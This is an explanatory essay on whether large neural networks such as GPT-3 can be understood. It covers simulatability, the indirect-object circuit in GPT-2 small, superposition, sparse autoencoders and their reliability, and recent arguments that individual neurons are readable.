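The largest GPT-3 model has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 64 times as many attention heads and 128 times as many neurons. An explanation that covered each head and neuron separately would therefore grow more slowly than the parameter count suggests, although each neuron in the largest model also has 16 times as many weights.

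### Calculations nobody can survey

The argument from size is older than large language models. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) makes a version of it about scientific simulations. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every element that bears on whether to accept its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know them all. Most simulations involve so many calculations, done so fast, that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. Humphreys contrasts this with a large scientific collaboration, in which no single member understands everything because the members divide the work.

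The argument from size depends largely on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys allows that a step in a proof may matter to one mathematician and be trivial to another. He also accepts that a simulation would stop being opaque if someone found an exact solution to its equations. A long calculation is therefore opaque only while nobody has a shorter account of it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence. The example supports the argument from size, but it also suggests how a large system could be understood, because physicists understand temperature without tracking every molecule.

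In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but suggests that because human capacity is limited, interpretations of it can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. GPT-3 is too large to be simulatable under any interpretation of "reasonable".

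A large model can make a prediction in only a few steps. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, may have a million endpoints and still reach each answer in 20 questions. GPT-3, however, uses nearly all its parameters for every token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need over 5,500 years to produce one token.

Lipton's test also applies to models other than neural networks. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact network. Researchers still use the test this way. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them.

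### What it took to explain one task in GPT-2 small

The effort that a detailed explanation has required is a better guide to the difficulty of explaining a network than the time needed to read out its parameters. Reading times exaggerate the difficulty, because nobody explains a network that way. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, an earlier OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs one narrow task. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and items. Across 100,000 of them, the model gave the correct name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. The researchers measured performance by the gap between the two scores, which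 averaged 3.56.

They developed path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy of it with three unrelated names. Then they ran the original again, but replaced what one head sent to a chosen later part of the network with what it had sent for the copy. If the gap between the scores fell sharply, that connection carried information the task needed. The researchers started with the heads that directly affected the output, then worked back towards the input by finding the heads that influenced those.

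They found a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out the task. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on where it first occurred. Four heads in the middle layers use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The full circuit, including supporting heads, contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

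Some of these heads were unexpected. Two lower the score of the correct name, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong. When the researchers switched off all three name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. These backup heads complicate ablation, the method of switching off a component to see what it does, because a component can be important even if removing it changes little.

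When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, the gap between the scores was still 87% of its original size. By that measure the explanation is quite faithful. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two performed alike when the researchers removed random heads or a whole group. But a search for the worst combinations found some that made the two differ by 3.09, nearly as much as the model's original score gap. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model can use.

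The explanation is also narrower than the 87% suggests. The averages preserved whatever the sentences had in common, including that a name should come next. So the circuit explains why the model chooses "Mary" over "John", but not why it chooses a name over any other word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent study of the same model and task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it requires "Mary" to be the model's top prediction, not just more likely than "John". Wang and colleagues also did not analyse the MLPs, although the model could not do the task without those after the first layer, and they could not explain why the four middle heads attend where they do.

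Still, the researchers used the circuit to predict errors on new inputs. Since the model relies on detecting a repeated name, they expected it to make more errors if both names occurred twice. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary caused no such rise. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

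GPT-3 has 64 times as many heads as GPT-2 small, which raises the number of pairs that might interact from about 10,000 to 42 million. The number of possible larger groups is higher still. Most of these combinations may be irrelevant to any given task, so the figures don't measure the work required, but researchers have to find out which ones matter. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, they found that some of the heads directly affecting the output did not attend to either name, which suggests a more complicated mechanism for the same task.

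In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers have found only a few by hand. He nevertheless bets that within five to ten years interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. On this view, large models take an enormous amount of work to explain, and the remedy is to automate that work.

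When interpretability research is automated, an AI system that appears to rediscover the indirect-object circuit, the best-known circuit, may only be recalling the paper about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts when asked about it. GPT-5 wrongly credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. Rediscovering this circuit would therefore be little evidence that a system could explain a task that nobody has studied.

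### Why an operating system is easier to understand

The Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code. No one has read them all carefully, yet programmers repair and extend it every day because people divided the code into named modules with limited connections between them. A programmer fixing a printer driver has to know what the driver exchanges with the rest of the system, but not how the system stores files. Linux fails Lipton's test of simulatability as badly as a neural network does, yet nobody concludes that it is incomprehensible.

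Linux largely has a different property, which Lipton calls decomposability, meaning that each part has an explanation that makes sense by itself. GPT-3 has parts too, but its engineers chose where each part goes, not what it does, so there is no manual that describes what layer 40 does.

The parts of GPT-3 are also closely connected. Every layer uses the residual stream and adds to it, so a head in an early layer can affect any later layer. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that a component's role can change when another component stops working. Individual neurons may not be the right modules either, if the theory of superposition is correct and networks store concepts in overlapping patterns across neurons.

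A network as large as GPT-3 could still be intelligible if someone found a good way to divide it into parts. But a good division is harder to find in a larger network, and a person checking a proposed one has far more places to miss something.

### Søgaard's test of five properties

The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard (2024) gives size a larger role. Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters. A doctor can similarly justify a diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by citing past patients with the same symptoms.

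Writers have blamed both kinds of opacity on five properties of neural networks. Søgaard tests whether each property is sufficient to cause opacity by adding it to a model that people consider transparent and checking whether the model becomes opaque. The test cases include a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which estimates from the training data how strongly each input, such as a word in a review, indicates each label, and combines these estimates.

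| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It computes with continuous values, not discrete symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output is not a weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its internal variables have no predefined meaning | No | No |
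| Incrementality | It learns from small batches, in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

One argument for this view uses the example of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. If it labels a short review positive, one can explain that four favourable words outweighed two unfavourable ones. As reviews get longer, the lists of words become too long for anyone to keep in mind, even though the classifier works in the same way. It still isn't training-opaque, because each of its parameters is a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the data.

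Incrementality can make even a small network hard to explain. A network with two parameters is easy to follow when it makes a prediction, but if it learned from thousands of examples in a random order that nobody recorded, no one can say how it arrived at those two values.

Nonlinearity fails the test because a small amount of it doesn't make a system hard to follow. Many tax systems are nonlinear, since a rate applies only above a threshold, and taxpayers can still follow them. Søgaard has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, and proposes as a bold hypothesis that none exists. The two-neuron network described earlier fits this hypothesis, because a reader can work out what it does in a minute or so even though its individual parameters are misleading.

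Size can easily make a model hard to explain under Søgaard's definition, because experts must see the reason "upon inspection", without a computer search. Nobody can survey a linear model with a million inputs, but a computer can list the ten inputs that contributed most to a prediction, and the parameters show exactly how the prediction would change without them. A neural network with a million parameters is the same size but much harder to explain, because the effect of one input depends on the others and can't be read directly from the parameters.

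Søgaard answers such objections by saying that a few nonlinear steps are easy to follow but long sequences of them are not, so the problem is still size. This is a good defence of the claim that nonlinearity alone doesn't make a model hard to follow. But it changes the meaning of "size" from the number of parameters to the number of interactions a person has to keep track of, which can differ greatly between models with the same number of parameters.

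The analysis does explain why making a network somewhat smaller does little to make it easier to follow. Søgaard notes that researchers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small loss in performance. If that worked for GPT-3, nearly 9 billion parameters would be left. Going further means replacing the network with a summary of it, and a shorter summary usually leaves out more of what the network does.

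### Access to GPT-3

Wang and colleagues could study GPT-2 small because OpenAI had published its weights, the parameters needed to run the model and examine its activations. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that it had released GPT-2 in full but offered GPT-3 only through an API, a service that lets customers send text to the model and receive its output. It explained that the income would pay for further research and that keeping control of the model would make it easier to respond to misuse. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that the company released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and August 2025.

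Size also limited access to these models. Tech Policy Press quotes an OpenAI statement that many of the models behind the API were very large and too expensive for most smaller businesses to run. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, several times the memory of a single high-end processor of its time.

Outsiders could therefore test GPT-3's behaviour but could not record its neurons' activations or switch off an attention head. Now they can't test it either. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in July 2023 that it would shut down the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, including the largest, which it sold as "davinci", and recommended a newer model, davinci-002, as a replacement. Only OpenAI could now check a claim about what happens inside the original.

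In an October 2022 email made public in a lawsuit, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model with roughly GPT-3's abilities that would run on consumer hardware (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He expected the release to discourage others from releasing similar models.

By then, others had built models of GPT-3's size that researchers could inspect. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters, to researchers who requested access. According to *GPT-Free*, an article on the release, anyone could download the smaller versions, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and Meta hoped that researchers would use them to study the effects of scale. The same year BigScience, an international research collaboration, published BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Researchers outside the large companies could then study a network of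 GPT-3's size with the methods that Wang and colleagues had used on GPT-2 small, if they could afford the hardware.

Meta also published a log of the failures and bugs its team encountered in three months of training OPT-175B. The log is relevant to Søgaard's question about training, which cannot be answered from the finished weights. Most developers disclose much less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

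### Trillion-parameter models and mixtures of experts

Access to weights is a smaller obstacle in 2026 than it was for GPT-3. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, though the leading models remain closed. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has one trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3. Google had already built a larger model, the 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer, by 2021, but *GPT-Free* notes that the company published the code without the trained weights.

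A trillion parameters does not mean a trillion-parameter calculation for each token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that only 49 billion of Mistral Large 4's parameters are active at a time. This is possible with a design called a mixture of experts. In place of one large MLP, a layer has many smaller ones, the "experts", and a small component called a router. For each token, the router scores the experts, and the layer runs only those with the highest scores. If x is the token's current list of numbers, the result is

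output = sum over the chosen experts e of g_e × MLP_e(x)

where g_e is a weight that depends on the expert's score. If a layer has 64 experts and runs four of them, each token uses one sixteenth of the expert parameters. The attention heads usually run for every token.

Developers choose this design to save money. The cost of producing a token depends mostly on the number of active parameters, so adding experts lets a model store more of what it learned in training without making each token much more expensive.

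Whether a model like Mistral Large 4 is harder to follow than GPT-3 depends on which of Lipton's two measures one uses. At one parameter a second, reading all of Mistral Large 4 would take almost 32,000 years. Working through a single token would take about 1,550 years, less than a third of the time for GPT-3. No person could do either, and the advantage over GPT-3 shrinks over a whole answer because different tokens go to different experts. An explanation also has to cover the router, which chooses the experts for each token.

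Training determines which tokens go to which expert. Engineers don't assign one expert to law and another to chemistry, and the division that training produces need not match any subject a person would recognise, so the experts may not be the modules that GPT-3 lacks.

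## The view that concepts are mixed together inside the network and must be separated

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This makes it hard to explain a network by finding out the job of each neuron, as programmers can do with the modules of Linux. Some researchers see this as the main obstacle to explanation. They think a network stores its concepts in patterns that overlap across many neurons, and that nobody can explain what it does with the concepts without first separating them.

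### Neurons that respond to cats and cars

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, tried to explain the image classifier InceptionV1 by following the connections between its neurons. Some neurons were easy to describe, such as those that respond to curves, but others were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no known visual property in common. Such a neuron interrupts this kind of explanation, because someone who finds that it raises the score for "car" still doesn't know why it also responds to cats or how later layers distinguish the two.

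In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) described neurons on a much larger scale. They showed GPT-4 pieces of text marked with a neuron's activations and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. A model then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score depended on how well these predictions correlated with the real activations, with 1 for a perfect description and about 0 for a useless one. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2.

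In a summary that AI Singapore reposted, OpenAI acknowledged that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly". According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the average score in one layer was 0.147, and scores fell sharply for neurons from larger models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons respond to all and only the text that their explanations pick out, and whether changing the neurons has the effect that the explanations imply. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates and little causal effect.

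OpenAI reported that people described neurons better than GPT-4 did, so the low scores might only mean that GPT-4 was bad at the task. But Bills and colleagues also searched for combinations of neurons that were easy to describe. In the layer where single neurons averaged 0.147, these combinations averaged 0.718. The comparison isn't even, because the search selected combinations for their high scores. It does show that the same method could describe some combinations of neurons in that layer much better than it usually described single neurons.

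### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent three features: "cat", "car" and "boat". The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Each feature gets a direction in that plane, an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart:

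cat = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the network adds their arrows. To read a feature back, it multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adds the results. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero, as the neurons described earlier do.

| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for cat, car, boat | After removing negatives |
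|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Boat | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone, but when two appear together, it recovers each at half strength. If all three appear, the network can't distinguish the result from an empty picture. The three directions are orderly, but anyone who examined the neurons separately would find them confusing, because every feature changes the first neuron's activation and both "car" and "boat" change the second's.

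### Why rare features can share space

Whether this arrangement is worth its errors depends on how often features appear together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. With two present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and the squared errors add up to 0.5. With three present they add up to 3. The average error is therefore

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

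Alternatively, the network could give "cat" and "car" a neuron each and not store "boat". Its best guess for "boat" would then always be the average value, p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). The two arrangements have the same error when p is one third, and sharing is better when the features are rarer than that. If each feature appears in one picture out of 100, sharing gives an error of 0.00015 and dropping "boat" gives 0.0099, about 65 times as much. If each appears in half of the pictures, sharing gives more than twice the error of dropping "boat".

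Leaving out a feature causes an error every time it appears, so the average error is roughly proportional to p. Sharing causes an error only when two features appear together, which has a probability proportional to p². This holds only because the network removes negative readings. Otherwise, a cat on its own would produce false readings of −0.5 for "car" and "boat", and sharing would cause an error every time any feature appeared.

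Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the same argument for n features by splitting the loss according to how many are active:

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + …

Here L₂, for example, is the contribution from inputs with two active features. When p is small, the terms for zero and one active features dominate, and sharing does little harm in those cases.

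Most concepts are rare in this sense. Few sentences mention San Francisco, and fewer still mention both it and immunology. A real network also has far more than two dimensions. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically overlap by about 0.009, compared with 0.5 in the example. A great many features can therefore share the space with only slight interference.

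### The toy model

To see whether training actually produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built small networks for which they knew the features in advance, because they had made them up. Each input was a list x of n numbers. Each number was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

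h = Wx
x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of parameters whose columns are the features' directions, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. The loss was the squared error for each feature, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to that feature.

With 20 features and room for five, a version of the model without the final max(0, …) always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. The full version did the same when every feature was always active. As features became rarer, it stored more than five, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more complex shapes. In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions form the triangle in the example above.

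This shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that superposition occurs in GPT-3 or any other large model. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspect that some of the neat geometry is peculiar to their model. Real features may also be less independent than the invented ones in the model. Words about cats and words about veterinary surgeons tend to occur together, so their features would interfere with each other more if they shared space.

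### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If features are directions that overlap across neurons, researchers must find those directions without knowing them in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to 1990s research that broke natural images into simple components and compared these components with the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

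Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Each recording is a list of numbers, x. The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, calculates how strongly each dictionary feature is present:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The list eᵢ and the number bᵢ are parameters that the autoencoder learns for feature i, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the dictionary, in which each feature has a direction dᵢ:

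x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

where c is a constant list and F is the number of features in the dictionary. Training adjusts all these parameters to minimise the average, over many recordings, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real and the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature and so encourages the autoencoder to explain each recording with few features. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Each fᵢ is multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ huge.

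Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but a count changes in jumps, so it gives no gradient for training to follow. Penalizing strength instead avoids this problem but causes shrinkage, where the autoencoder underestimates the strength of features. If a feature of length 1 is present at strength 1, the loss for an estimated strength f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each recording.

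The result is a numbered list of directions without names. To name one, researchers collect passages on which it is active, and a person or a language model proposes what the passages have in common. They then test the proposal on other passages. Barez and colleagues recommend changing the network to test three more things, namely whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's output, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. The first two tests matter because a feature can be active on every mention of a bridge without influencing what the model writes about bridges.

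The method also works on the image classifier where this line of research began. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied it to a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split the neuron into a feature for each orientation, plus a leftover feature that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the leftover feature shrank and the two single-orientation features grew. The autoencoder also found features for curves at angles that no neuron had seemed to cover. Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic survey.

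### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In the largest demonstration of the method, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, though this does not mean that they accounted for 65% of the model's behaviour.

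One feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was also active on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Greek and Russian, and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Another feature seemed to represent errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. The researchers then tested whether the feature affected the output, which a list of passages that activate it could not show. When they increased its activation on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they decreased it on faulty code,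 the model gave the result that the code would have produced without the fault.

Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the dictionary's features merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use the descriptions to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features on average. This is the most direct evidence that directions across neurons are better units of analysis than the neurons themselves, although in 2026 some researchers began to argue that earlier work had misinterpreted the neurons.

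The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appear more often in text were more likely to have a feature. The researchers estimate that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion active features. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but 65% of them never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million.

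Templeton and colleagues think the full set of features may be orders of magnitude larger than the set they found, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. They also admit that they have no direct measure of success. Training the dictionary minimises reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, but researchers want an accurate and understandable account of the model, and nobody knows how closely the two goals match. A network may also spread a feature over several layers, in which case a dictionary for one layer will miss part of it.

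"Scaling Monosemanticity" is also careful about what individual features mean. The dictionaries contained features for deception, power-seeking and secrecy, but a deception feature doesn't show that the model lies, because a model needs some representation of lying to read a novel. Outsiders couldn't check the findings because Anthropic kept the model's weights and size secret.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

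If a dictionary recovers the concepts that a network really uses, two dictionaries for the same layer should contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one dictionary with its closest partner in the other and counted a pair as shared if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

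For Pythia 160M, a small open language model, the two dictionaries of 32,768 features had only 42% of their features in common. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A researcher who trained only the other dictionary would have missed it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

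Their lowest figures come from autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, the kind Templeton and colleagues used, agreed more often. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features, was over 250 times the size of the one for Llama. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of those features would reappear in a second run.

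Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is a higher rate than Paulo and Belrose found, but they used a smaller dictionary and a looser rule for matching features. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never.

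The unstable features mattered less. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned a "substring", or fragment of a word, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

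Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of the activation space in each run. On this account, the autoencoders find the information in the same region but divide it up differently, just as two surveyors can correctly map the same field with different pairs of axes. The overlap is less impressive than it sounds, since the region takes up around 60% of the available dimensions and even random regions of that size would overlap considerably. If the explanation is right, part of the original goal cannot be met, because someone who wants to know which concepts the network uses in that region would have no reason to prefer one dictionary to another.

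In the example with two neurons, the activations 0.5 and 0.87 can mean "cat and car", but they could equally mean a fourth feature, say "lorry", that points directly away from "boat". Researchers can't tell from the activations alone which is correct. According to Barez and colleagues, mathematicians can guarantee a unique answer when the directions in the dictionary overlap very little, but large language models probably don't meet this condition. One recent remedy is to retrain the language model together with its dictionary so that the directions stay nearly perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover, but researchers are then explaining the altered model rather than the original.

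### Features that split or absorb one another

The size of a dictionary also affects which concepts it contains. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting. Splitting can be an improvement, as when a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Coarser and finer dictionaries can both be accurate, and a researcher can choose whichever suits the question. But if every larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, there may be no fixed number of concepts to find. Templeton and colleagues say that they cannot estimate the number and are not sure that "all the features" is the right way to think about it.

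Absorption is a more serious fault because it makes a feature's name misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that appears to mean "starts with S" but stays off for the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" also represents its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activations for "short" consist of one unit in a "starts with S" direction and one unit in a perpendicular direction for the word itself. Using a separate feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activations just as well with an activation of only √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ.

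A person checking the "starts with S" feature would find that every passage that activates it fits the name, and would probably accept the name. They would then wrongly conclude that the network had not registered the first letter of "short". Researchers can catch the mistake by training a simple classifier on labelled examples of words that start with S and looking for words that the classifier detects but the feature misses. To do this, they must already suspect a particular concept, whereas much of the appeal of a dictionary is that it can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for.

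### Readable features in random networks

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a method for finding what a network has learned should find nothing in it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used each description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated that feature.

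In many cases, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding. The scores then fell almost to the level of guessing, which showed that the scoring method could detect a lack of structure. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure in the random networks came from the text. Any given word is rare, and a random network may keep different words far enough apart for an autoencoder to find them. A feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about bridges.

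Heap and colleagues found differences between the trained and random networks, and they don't conclude that dictionaries of trained models are worthless. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The smallest trained models also scored better than their random copies. But description scores can only show that features are easier to describe, not that the model acquired them in training. This is a problem for studies that rely on those scores alone, including part of the comparison between features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet.

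Experiments that change the model's output are better evidence, because a random network produces no sensible text to change. But holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum puts the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so the experiment shows what the feature can do but not what it normally does. Templeton and colleagues came closer to normal use with a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to complete "John feels". They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effects responded to people wanting to be alone and to expressions of sadness. Some of the most active features merely responded to words such as "be" and "alone", and were less useful for explaining the answer.

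## The view that individual neurons can already be read

Sparse autoencoders are a remedy for polysemantic neurons, which mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that few neurons are polysemantic and that researchers can study most neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is partly disputing his own earlier conclusions. He helped write *Zoom In*, which made polysemantic neurons famous, and he started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. By its most generous measure, that project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the new essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Parts of the thesis are supported by three 2026 studies that are more technical, two of them by researchers outside Goodfire.

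### Two famous examples, looked at again

The neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was the field's standard example of a neuron that detects unrelated things. Cammarata's team now thinks it detects a V shape, according to Gao's (2026) Chinese news article about Cammarata's essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Fox faces, flames and fireboat jets also activate it, while balls, wheels and other round things suppress it.

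Cammarata blames the earlier reading on the tools. One common tool, feature visualisation, adjusts the pixels of an artificial picture step by step, in whatever way most raises a neuron's activation. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the pictures, and researchers took the neuron for an animal detector. Cammarata's team made the procedure follow the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for what most strongly suppressed the neuron.

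The other example was a car detector that sent its output to several neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, thought the network stored "car" in a combination of the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination. In Gao's account, the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and they pass this information to circuits for cars as well as dogs. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published one.

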